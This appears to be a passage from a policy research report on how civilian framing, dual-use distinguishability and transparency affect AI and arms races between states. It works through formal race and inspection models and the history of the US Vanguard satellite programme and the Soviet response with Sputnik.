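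The signalling model from the previous section suggests a more limited effect. When a technology's civilian and military uses are easy to tell apart, a hostile state cannot look purely civilian without giving up most of the military benefit, so looking civilian is good evidence of peaceful aims. When the uses are hard to tell apart, almost any state can look civilian, so the rival keeps its earlier trust or fear. The difficulty of telling them apart therefore does the most harm between states that already distrust each other.

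Integration also gives peaceful governments good reasons to turn inspectors away, so a refusal is weaker evidence of hostility. In the earlier worked example, a refusal cut a rival's belief that the state was peaceful from 0.5 to 0.11. If inspections threatened so many secrets that only 40 per cent of peaceful states and 5 per cent of hostile ones accepted, a refusal would cut that belief only to 0.39.

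A new technology can change what outsiders can see. The idea of dual-use distinguishability came partly from research on 3D printing in nuclear programmes, where the same machines could hide a state's intentions or reveal them. Weapons laboratories and reactor builders both use these printers, which build parts in layers from a digital file. An inspector can get some idea of what an ordinary factory makes from its moulds and special tools. A printer offers fewer clues, and its owner can switch to a different part by loading another file.

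But 3D printers also produce digital records, and some manufacturers already fit them with remote sensors for business reasons. A government that opened these records to inspectors could show more clearly than before what it was making, and a weapons programme would struggle to fake the same pattern. Some files would still be ambiguous. If an inspector found one for a plutonium sphere, the company might say it was for an experiment.

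More ambiguity doesn't always bring a crisis closer, because rivals may be slower to react to a weapons programme that passes as civilian. It can also make them suspect an energy programme that really is civilian. 3D printing may make little difference, since states could already make many bomb parts with ordinary tools.

### AI at each stage of development

In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) applies distinguishability to foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Hickey, who works at OpenAI, looks separately at a model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems people build with it, and its deployment.

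The inputs to AI are data, algorithms and computing power. Hickey considers algorithms the hardest to classify as civilian or military and computing power the easiest, though still not easy. A data centre that trains leading models uses so much power and gives off so much heat that satellites and sensors may detect it. Only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, which helps outsiders track the supply of chips. A rival can therefore get some idea of how much computing power a country has, but not what it is used for. The data for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task, would reveal more. A set of labelled images of missile launchers would strongly suggest a military purpose, but a rival would have to obtain it.

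Governments may also deliberately share computing power between civilian and military users. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, pledged in a new AI strategy to support and use the Genesis Mission's scientific computing platform so that its own weapons developers would benefit (Department of War, 2026).

At the capability stage, civilian and military uses become harder to tell apart as models become more general. A model that can plan far ahead is useful to both a shipping company and a general staff, and one that helps doctors with diagnosis could help medics sort casualties on a battlefield. Capabilities are also uncertain. An analyst can estimate a missile's range, but the only way to find out what a model can do is to test it, and armed forces usually test in secret.

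A rival can judge a model's use more easily once it is part of a weapon, because military hardware is specialised. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system that works against short- and medium-range missiles but not against longer-range ones. By deploying it, the United States could show that it was worried about Iran and not about Russia. Software on an ordinary computer can't show intent in this way. Foundation models might help analysts tell military from civilian activity by searching large amounts of satellite and sensor data for patterns. But they also make false information easier to produce, and Hickey leaves open which effect is larger.

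For deployment, Hickey proposes the ratio *y*/*x*, where *y* is the percentage improvement in military capabilities that results from an *x* per cent improvement in civilian models. When the ratio is close to 1, civilian progress is also military progress, and an outsider can hardly separate them. In July 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low because armed forces had made very little use of foundation models.

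That judgement is now out of date. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War ordered that the latest commercial models reach its staff within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. That target would leave outsiders little time to notice a model moving from civilian to military use, though it doesn't show how much each new model improves military capability.

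The strategy also weakens the rules that AI companies set for the use of their products, which Hickey thought were a useful boundary. The department told its officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts within 180 days. If a company accepts those terms, a rival can no longer rely on the company's public usage policy to judge what the armed forces do with its models.

### From a hospital to a military planning staff

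OpenAI's products show what an outsider could observe as a general model moves from civilian to military work. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, which runs on its general GPT-5 models and went through testing led by doctors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare*. The first customers, including Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, were publicly known, but each hospital controls its patient data and can hold its own encryption keys (AJMC, 2026). An outsider could therefore learn who the customers were and what the product was for, but not what staff typed into it.

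A month later, the Department of War announced in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The platform's models are modified versions of the public ones. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that they were approved for sensitive but unclassified data, and that approval for secret work was much harder to get. The military version of ChatGPT handles unclassified documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. By September, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users. Fortune (2026) put the value of OpenAI's defence contract at up to $200 million.

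Suppose that a planning staff then adapted the same model to draft war plans on a secret network. This step is hypothetical for ChatGPT, but it is in line with the January strategy, which calls for leading models at all classification levels and for AI agents that help with everything from campaign planning to strikes. An outsider could observe roughly the following:

| Step | Visible from outside | Hidden |
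|---|---|---|
| Training the general model | The data centre and its approximate size | Which customers will use the model, and for what |
| Public release | What the model can do in ordinary use | What it could do after fine-tuning on secret data |
| Hospital contract | The customer and the stated purpose | The staff's questions and the model's answers |
| Unclassified military contract | The customer, the maximum price, the number of users and the general types of work | Which documents the staff work on |
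| Secret war planning | Perhaps a strategy document or a budget line | Almost everything else |

Outsiders' knowledge changes most with the unclassified military contract, which they know about mainly because the Pentagon advertised it. The contract did not require a silo or a test range that a satellite could photograph. When Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that military staff would get "the same advanced AI that businesses use every day", as quoted in Fox Business' *War Department to partner with OpenAI to integrate ChatGPT into GenAI.mil*. A more secretive government could have given its armed forces the same tools without telling anyone.

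As with 3D printers, usage records could in principle show whether an AI system is being used for civilian or military purposes. But hospitals and military planners would both refuse to give their records to a foreign government, because the records would reveal confidential information about patients or military plans.

### Firms and countries

If the technology reveals so little, a rival has to look at who controls it. Kot criticises earlier work, including Hickey's, for concentrating on technical features. Taiwan has long dominated the production of advanced chips, yet this worries Washington less than China's technological rise, so something other than the chips must explain the difference.

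Kot therefore adds the firm and the country to the analysis. A rival will want to know how close a firm is to the armed forces and how far the government can direct it. The rival can judge military ties from the firm's defence revenue, joint laboratories and executives' careers. The government may direct the firm through, for example, ownership, subsidies or special shares that carry a veto. Military ties and government control do not always go together, since a state-owned company may make only consumer goods and a private one may make only weapons.

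Suspicion can then spread from firms to the whole country. If a firm under export restrictions can reappear under a new name, checking one company at a time becomes futile, and a rival may start to treat every company in the country as a possible military supplier. Kot expects this to be more likely where two kinds of ties look close:

- Civil-military integration, meaning how far a country's civilian and defence industries share technology, people and factories. Signs include a national strategy such as China's military-civil fusion, military purchases of commercial technology, and former defence firms that now sell to civilians. (Vaynman and Volpe's "integration" describes a technology, whereas this describes a country's industry.)
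- State-business relations, meaning how far private firms have to serve the government's goals. In some economies, investors control most large firms. In others, officials influence firms through ownership, cheap credit and personal ties, and could more easily press them to help the armed forces.

On this theory, a civilian label on the same data centre would be more believable in a country where companies can refuse military requests. Kot tests the theory on a single case, American export controls against China, and warns that it may not hold elsewhere.

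The ties between civilian and military industry are also difficult to measure. A national strategy for joining the two may mean that they are already close, or that the government thought they were too far apart. Kot cites research finding that the United States has a larger and more mature security-related technology sector than China, and that it mixes public and private institutions more deeply. The Pentagon's 30-day rule is a clear case of military demand for commercial technology, so a Chinese analyst who used Kot's indicators would have reason to distrust American civilian labels too.

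Kot accepts that whether a rival can tell civilian from military use at the level of a country depends more on perception than on material fact. This makes cause and effect hard to separate, because officials who already fear a country may interpret its ordinary business ties as military ones. In the 1909 Declaration of London, governments tried to divide wartime cargoes into goods for war, goods with both military and peaceful uses, and goods with little military use. They dropped these distinctions when the world wars broke out because they reasoned that any trade would free resources for the enemy's armed forces.

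## What transparency does in arms-race models

A government that cannot tell its rival's civilian AI from its military AI has to guess how much of that AI to treat as a threat. Arms-race models show how that guess affects how much each side arms, and what happens when better information replaces it. Transparency can mean showing a rival a programme's aims, capabilities or activities, and revealing one can have the opposite effect of revealing another. In several models, a race becomes more dangerous once each side learns how capable the other is.

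### Richardson's reaction model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, wrote one of the first formal models of an arms race in 1919. In its symmetric form, two countries hold *x* and *y* units of arms and adjust them over time:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly a country reacts to its rival's arms, and *a* is how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. The constant *g* stands for grievances, which make a country arm even against an unarmed rival. Each side's arms settle at *g*/(*a* − *k*) only if *a* is larger than *k*. If *k* is larger, every increase provokes a bigger one and both sides keep arming.

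Richardson counted only arms. To bring in framing, we can add one illustrative term that is not in the original model. Let *c* be the rival's stock of civilian AI, and let θ (theta) be the share of it that a government counts as military, from 0 to 1. The government then reacts to *y* + θ*c* instead of *y*. If the two countries are alike, arms settle at

(*g* + *k*θ*c*) / (*a* − *k*).

With *a* = 1, *k* = 0.5, *g* = 1 and *c* = 4, each side ends up with 2 units of arms if θ is 0, 4 if θ is 0.5 and 6 if θ is 1. The stock of civilian AI is the same in each case, so suspicion alone can triple the level of arms. If one government counts all of its rival's civilian AI as military and the other counts none, the suspicious government settles at about 4.7 units and the trusting one at about 3.3. The trusting government holds more than the 2 units it would have if neither were suspicious, because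 it is reacting to its rival's additional weapons.

In this model, framing changes the level of arms but not the stability of the race, because stability depends on whether *a* exceeds *k*, and θ affects neither. This would no longer hold if a military label made a government react more strongly to every weapon its rival built, since that would raise *k*.

It would also fail if civilian AI grew along with arms, for example because the armed forces paid for data centres that companies also used. Suppose each unit of arms adds 1.5 units of civilian AI to the original 4. Arms still settle at 2 when θ is 0, but they settle at 16 when θ is 0.5 and grow without limit once θ passes two thirds. Suspicion that rises with the rival's arms is less dangerous, because θ cannot go above 1. If civilian AI stayed at 4 and θ were 0.3 times the rival's arms, up to that limit, both sides' arms would climb to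 6 and stop.

Now suppose both governments assume θ is 0.5, and inspections then show how much of the civilian AI the armed forces really use. If the true share is 0.2, arms fall from 4 to 2.8. If it is 0.8, they rise to 5.2. The average of those two results is 4, the same as before. Transparency about activities therefore reduces arms in this model only if governments had overestimated this share.

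*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews the evidence on whether more arms make war more likely and finds it mixed. Richardson and Wallace found that rapid arming and war tend to go together, but later researchers found this only for some kinds of arms race.

### Knowing how capable a rival is

In Richardson's model, countries follow a fixed rule, whereas in more recent models they make choices that depend on what they know. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum *M*, then picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

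If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's AI works, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In one, no team knows any capability, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own, and in the last, every team knows everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

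| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *M* | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would gain it anything. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. Companies now test their models against their rivals' every few weeks, so the description fits them poorly.

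The comparison between the last two columns matters more for governments today. When *M* is large and enmity is high, it is safer for teams not to know each other's capabilities. With two teams, *M* = 10 and *e* = 1, a team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if that capability is below 2. The winner's capability is below 2 only if both teams' capabilities are, which happens 4 per cent of the time. If both capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever its lead is below 1, because a rival that close could drop all its precautions and overtake it. The lead is that small 19 per cent of the time.

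Public knowledge is safer when there is less enmity and *M* is small (fourth row). Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information then, and to keep it private when capability or enmity is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

In their model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption in a race between two states. They keep the choice between safety and performance, but let the weaker state win by luck. If one state's performance is ahead by *d*, it wins with probability

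1 / (1 + e^(−*md*)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65 per cent when *m* is 6 and 88 per cent when *m* is 20.

Risk generally rises with decisiveness, since a state has little reason to cut safety for a lead that hardly helps it. Decisiveness also determines whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier when decisiveness, *m*, is above 6 and safer when it is below. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety to win. In a very decisive race, the second effect outweighs the first.

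Risk in the model is also higher when the eventual loser runs dangerous tests of its own. Each state then bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it invests less in safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviets had only 4 missiles, compared with their own 40. On this account, the race might not have happened if the Americans had known the true numbers.

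The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after it learned the truth about the Soviet arsenal. Ignorance may have started the build-up, but something else kept it going, which makes the case weaker than it looks.

The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast how long a bomb would take. They greatly increased spending and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

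*Safety Not Guaranteed* is a related model of how a state acts when it has fallen behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Hatz notes that, in this model, safety research can increase risk by encouraging states to deploy immature systems sooner. In *The IAEA Solution*, the lagging state can sometimes agree to give up one kind of technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader. Such a deal requires each side to know roughly who is ahead.

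All these models assume that the competitors are already racing, so they cannot show whether a civilian label would persuade a rival to stay out of the race. They do apply to openness, which is often part of a civilian framing. A programme that publishes its results like a university laboratory shows its rivals how far it has got. This may make the race less intense if the programme is far ahead or if a small lead would not matter much. If two countries are months apart and both expect whoever reaches superintelligence first to dominate, the same publications could lead both to cut back on safety.

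Secrecy may not be a realistic alternative. Hatz cites Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security and concluded that an AI project guarded just as closely would still leak its main ideas.

### When inspectors learn too much

The race models take what a rival knows as given. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, instead let a state choose whether to open itself to monitoring, and ask why states so rarely do. Transparency here is about a state's activities, in particular whether it is secretly arming.

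The model has a state that might arm and a state that wants to stop it. The monitoring state can attack, build up its own forces or offer a settlement. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer, and may then secretly invest in weapons. An investment succeeds with probability λ in each period. If the investment has not yet succeeded, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. Detection is less likely without inspectors, when the monitoring state has to rely on spies and satellites.

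A deal holds only if cheating does not pay. Let *S* be what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, *G* the gain from getting the weapons, *C* the cost of one period's investment and δ the weight a state gives to the next period. A deal without inspections can work if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *C*.

The left side is the reward that a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain. For example, if δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, *S* = 2, *C* = 0.1 and *G* = 10, spies and satellites must catch cheating in at least 39 per cent of periods. If *G* rises to 15, they must catch it in 66 per cent. A technology that could shift the balance of power therefore needs much closer monitoring.

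If spies and satellites are not good enough, a state can admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would see any cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal.

In practice, inspectors also learn other secrets, as in the earlier example of the drone factory, and the monitoring state may then prefer to attack or arm. A deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. For some technologies, no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

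A small difference can block an agreement. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed on other points, as Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*. But the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, for which they would have needed inspections.

The trade-off is milder when there are few other secrets near the activity being inspected. Coe and Vaynman compare a state with a free press and civilian-owned sites to one with a government-controlled press and military-owned sites. Inspections threaten the second state more. By the same reasoning, an AI programme with no defence work in its buildings could admit inspectors at less risk than one that shares a data centre with the armed forces.

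*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can improve monitoring but also make espionage more effective. Daley applies this point to a possible agreement under which the United States and China would declare their large AI training runs in advance. Records of chip use could show that neither side was hiding a run. The same records, combined with data on electricity, hiring and supplies, might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers.

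Daley describes a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see. Its rival's politicians then use the remaining uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley also assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress, but a government that expects a lasting advantage from being first would have no reason to warn its rival.

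### Hidden programmes and preventive war

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models a state that can invest in weapons that would quickly change the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war is enough to stop the state from investing. If the rival cannot see it, the state may be tempted to invest and present its rival with finished weapons. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence of an investment.

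Suppose the new weapons would do the rival 10 units of harm, while a preventive war would do it 3 units and certainly stop them. The rival should attack if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that a secret programme exists. A civilian label would rarely prevent the attack, because in the earlier worked example it reduced the probability that a programme was hostile only from 50 to 47 per cent.

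In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) see the same danger in a race to superintelligence. If the first country to build it could disable other countries' nuclear deterrents, a rival might attack that country's data centres before the project was finished. A country could avoid this risk only if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals did not understand what was at stake or thought they could still win. Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide a project of that size.

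Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that verification could work, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and have few ties to the wider economy. This is hard to reconcile with how companies now build AI. Vaynman and Volpe placed AI among the hardest technologies to verify, and Daley notes that one computing cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Katzke and Futerman's view would be more plausible if governments moved superintelligence research into separate facilities.

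Debs and Monteiro trace preventive war to hidden investment. Coe and Vaynman reply that this cannot be the whole explanation, since a state with nothing to hide could allow inspections. To refuse them, it must also fear what its rival would do with the information. Their main case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow him. His obstruction left other governments unsure whether the programmes had ended, and the United States invaded in 2003.

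### Deliberate ambiguity

Saddam may also have wanted other governments to stay unsure. When he told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models this motive. The model concerns transparency about capabilities, meaning whether a state has the weapons. Saddam could have had both reasons for refusing inspectors, so Iraq is not strong evidence for either model over the other.

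In this model, a strong state faces a weak one that can try to build advanced weapons. The weak state then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and the strong state decides whether to attack. The strong state may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always attacks, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the weak state is probably unarmed. There is a small chance that the weak state would share its weapons with terrorists.

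Suppose, for illustration, that half of strong states are doves, 30 per cent are opportunists and 20 per cent are hawks. An unarmed state loses 12 if it is attacked, and an armed one loses 2. A weapons programme costs 3 and succeeds three times in four. If inspections always reveal the truth, a state that does not build faces an attack half the time and loses 6 on average. The state will therefore build, because doing so reduces its average loss to about 4.8, including the cost of the programme. The loss is smaller because successful weapons deter the opportunists.

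Without inspections, the strong state cannot tell whether the weak one is armed, so arming no longer changes the chance of an attack. Weapons only reduce the damage, and they are worth their cost only if the chance of an attack is above 40 per cent. A weak state may now go unarmed, because opportunists' doubts about whether it is armed give it some protection. But if it never armed, opportunists would work this out and attack.

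Ambiguity about whether a weak state is armed can reduce arming, and if weapons are costly enough, even the strong state prefers not to know. But some opportunistic states will attack a weak state that turns out to be armed. If such mistakes are common, the weak state would be better off with inspections.

Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, adds a reason for a country with two enemies to stay ambiguous about its military capacity. One enemy would attack if the country looked weak, and the other would attack first if the country seemed to be growing strong, so revealing its capacity could bring a war in either case.

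It is not clear how far this applies to AI. The United States and China both have powerful armed forces, and neither needs its rivals to be unsure about its AI to deter an invasion. The model better fits a smaller country, such as one that calls its AI programme civilian but leaves a stronger neighbour unsure whether the results have military uses.

Great powers more often have to decide when to reveal a secret capability they already have. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that revealing a capability may gain a state political influence but may also help its rival find countermeasures that make the capability less effective. They expect a state to reveal more when it could duplicate the capability and when its rival would struggle to respond.

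On this reasoning, a government might publicise the size of its computing clusters, because a rival cannot quickly match them, but hide a method for breaking into military networks, because a software update could defeat it. A rival that sees only the clusters may overestimate or underestimate the programme.

### Aims, capabilities and activities

A national AI laboratory can be open about some things and closed about others. Its government might declare the programme's aims by promising never to use the models for war, disclose its capabilities by publishing the models' test scores, or reveal its activities by letting foreign inspectors check what the computers are doing.

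A government's aims are the hardest thing for it to show. In the 2008 model, inspectors can check whether a state has weapons but not what it would do with them. Statements about aims can still help when nearly every government wants to avoid an arms race, as Baliga and Sjöström showed in their 2004 model of Hawk and Dove messages. Otherwise, rivals have to infer a government's aims from what it gives up.

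Showing capabilities helps when it reveals a wide gap, or when a small lead matters little. It is most dangerous in a close and decisive race between hostile states. The four-month gap between OpenAI's first reasoning model and DeepSeek's would count as close. Showing a capability can also change what a rival believes about a state's aims. In Baliga and Sjöström's 2008 model, a state may keep quiet about weapons it has, because revealing them would make it look like the kind of state that shares them with terrorists.

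These models support transparency about activities most strongly, because it can avert a preventive war and lets a peaceful state prove that it is not arming. But it works only if the inspected state can limit what else the inspectors learn. The Richardson example also shows that an honest inspection can reveal more military use than the rival had assumed.

One kind of transparency is difficult to provide without another. Training records that show what a laboratory is doing may also show how advanced it is, which could speed up a close race. But a company that publishes its best model shows rivals what it can build without showing which armed forces are using it.

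## American civilian space programmes and the Soviet response

During the Cold War, the United States presented two large space programmes as civilian, a scientific satellite in 1955 and the Space Shuttle in the 1970s. Both had a military side that it hid or played down in public, and the Soviet government responded to each with a programme of its own. Enough Soviet documents are now public to show how officials in Moscow interpreted the civilian label, which researchers can only assume when they model arms races.

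### A scientific satellite with a second purpose

In the early 1950s American leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack and knew little about Soviet forces. The Air Force wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit, but nobody had settled whether a country's control of its airspace extended into space. A study group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned in 1952 that a satellite over Soviet territory might count as a violation of sovereignty, according to NASA's *Korolev and Freedom of Space*. In February 1955 a panel advising President Eisenhower on surprise attack suggested that the United States launch a small scientific satellite before any spy satellites. The panel expected this to help establish "freedom of space", the right to pass over any country in orbit.

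The International Geophysical Year, a worldwide programme of research on the Earth and its upper atmosphere, was due to run from July 1957 to December 1958. At a meeting in Rome in October 1954, its organisers had called for satellites to be launched as part of the programme.

The staff of the National Security Council combined the two ideas in NSC 5520, a secret draft policy of 20 May 1955. The council's declassified file *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957) contains the full text. The planners proposed a satellite of 5 to 10 pounds at a cost of about $20 million. They wanted the government to stress its peaceful purposes and to launch it under international auspices, provided the arrangement did not slow the programme down, reveal how the rocket worked, restrict later American satellites or imply that the United States needed other countries' permission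 to fly satellites over them.

The planners also listed military benefits. Data on the upper atmosphere would help missile designers, and tracking a satellite would be good practice for tracking an incoming missile. Eisenhower approved the plan on 27 May. Hall (1992), in *The Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, calls the scientific satellite a "stalking horse" for the military ones. The science was genuine, so the civilian label was true, but the label left out one of the government's main reasons for the programme.

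Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, expected the civilian label to meet resistance. In an annex to NSC 5520, he predicted that Soviet propaganda would exploit any American success, partly by alleging military dangers, and he wanted people from many countries to speak up for the project. He also wrote that the prestige at stake made it "a race that we cannot afford to lose". Two years later, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Eisenhower told the public that the United States had never treated the satellite project as a race.

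### Keeping the satellite apart from missiles

On 29 July 1955 the White House press secretary, James Hagerty, announced that the United States would launch small satellites during the Geophysical Year. Hall recounts that two days earlier, Eisenhower and his advisers had agreed to present the project in the announcement as a contribution to world science and not connect it with missiles.

A committee then had to choose a rocket. The Army offered one based on its existing Redstone missile. The Naval Research Laboratory offered better scientific instruments and a new rocket, Vanguard, that its engineers would develop partly from a research rocket. The committee chose Vanguard in August 1955. NASA's history gives reasons for the choice other than Vanguard's civilian appearance. The Navy's instruments suited the scientific spirit of the Geophysical Year, and the committee considered putting them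 on the Army's missile until members began to worry about rivalry between the two services. By some accounts, one member's absence through illness decided the vote.

In his *Statement by the President Summarizing Facts* (Eisenhower, 1957), issued five days after Sputnik's launch, Eisenhower said that the government had deliberately kept the Vanguard satellite programme separate from missile work to emphasise its scientific purposes and to avoid disrupting the missile programmes. He added that the United States could already have put a satellite in orbit if it had merged the two.

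The United States gave up speed, so this was more than talk. But it did not distinguish peaceful intent from military ambition, since a government seeking military advantage would also have wanted to protect its missile programmes from a scientific side project.

The announcement did commit Eisenhower to launching a satellite. By the spring of 1957 the estimated cost of Vanguard had risen from $20 million to $110 million. He complained that the scientists had "gold-plated" their instruments, but he conceded that the government had to continue because it had promised a satellite in public. The promise did not commit him to keeping the Army out, however. On 8 October 1957, the day before he explained the separation to the public, he asked his defence secretary to have the Army prepare one of its rockets to launch a satellite.

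### Soviet decisions from 1954 to 1957

The Soviet programme began with Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of the R-7, the first Soviet intercontinental missile. He had dreamed of space travel since the 1930s and spent years trying to interest the government in it. The account below draws mainly on Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* and the documents in the Wilson Center's *New Sources on Sputnik*.

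| Date | Soviet step | What Soviet officials knew or believed about the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 1954 | Korolev sends the government a proposal for a satellite, six days after it orders the R-7. It later permits exploratory research. | Korolev encloses material on American satellite research. |
| Autumn 1954, announced 16 April 1955 | The Academy of Sciences sets up a commission on space travel. | Soviet delegates in Rome have heard an American-sponsored call for satellites. |
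| 8 August 1955 | Party leaders commit the country to a satellite. | Hagerty has announced the American one ten days earlier. |
| 30 January 1956 | Ministers order Object D, a scientific satellite weighing 1,000 to 1,400 kg. | The Americans plan to launch during the Geophysical Year. |
| 15 February 1957 | Ministers approve two far simpler satellites, to fly before the Geophysical Year begins. | Korolev believes that the Americans secretly tried to launch one in September 1956 and failed. |
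| 2 October 1957 | Korolev signs the order to launch on 4 October instead of 6 October. | He fears that an American talk in Washington on 6 October will coincide with a launch. |

A document from the Communist Party's Central Committee shows that party leaders committed to building a satellite on 8 August 1955 (CPSU Central Committee, 1955). Some older histories place the main decision on 30 August, when Korolev won over the commission that ran the defence industry.

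The commission that the Soviet Academy of Sciences announced in April 1955 had no authority to build anything. *Sputnik remembered* (Siddiqi, 2017) describes it as little more than a front that let scientists write articles about space. American newspapers reported it, the CIA discussed it in a top-secret estimate, and a month later the drafters of NSC 5520 cited it alongside a belief that leading Soviet scientists were working on a satellite. American officials mistook the commission for a working programme, and Siddiqi thinks their anxiety was one reason, though not the most important, for Eisenhower's decision to announce a satellite.

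The American announcement then gave Korolev an argument he had lacked. On 5 August 1955 he and two senior officials wrote to the Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin, enclosing a folder of translated American press articles. In *Note of M. V. Khrunichev, V. M. Riabikov, and S. P. Korolev* (1955), they described a 45 kg American design as "intended for scientific purposes" without questioning this. They still asked for a Soviet satellite, writing that it would serve both science and military technology and could photograph territory to make accurate maps.

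The civilian label therefore reached Soviet leaders unchanged, and they approved a competing programme three days later. The letter is imperfect evidence of Soviet beliefs, because its writers were lobbying for a project. But they did not mention a hidden American military purpose, though they had good reason to if they thought it would alarm the leaders.

Prestige explains the Soviet response better than fear does. In July 1955, before the American announcement, Korolev's colleague Tikhonravov completed a new study of satellites, and Korolev added that a satellite would have "enormous political significance" as evidence of Soviet technology. The armed forces were much less interested. Siddiqi reports that at the meeting on 30 August, the officer in charge of buying missiles told Korolev that nobody would consider a satellite until the R-7 had finished its tests.

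Soviet engineers also missed the separation between Vanguard and the missile programmes. In *Proposal On the First Launches of Artificial Earth Satellites* (Korolev, 1957), which led to the decision of February 1957, Korolev wrote that one version of Vanguard used as its first stage the Redstone, the missile that the American committee had turned down. He also reported a secret American launch attempt in September 1956, which was really a test of an Army missile with sand in its dummy upper stage. The United States had published its satellite plans and was coordinating the schedule with foreign scientists, but Soviet scientists expected the Americans to keep quiet until they had succeeded, as Khrushchev's son recalled in Stabroek News' *The making of Sputnik* (2007).

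### Freedom of space

Sputnik flew over many countries in October 1957, and no government lodged a diplomatic protest. On 8 October Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", by establishing freedom of space. NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air* adds that Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite.

The United States got the precedent for satellite overflight that NSC 5520 had sought, but a Soviet satellite set it. The American civilian label contributed mainly by accident, because the announcement of July 1955 started a competition that the Soviet Union won. Having been the first to fly a satellite over other countries, Moscow could hardly argue that satellites needed permission. It also planned to photograph foreign territory, which gave it another reason to want overflight allowed.

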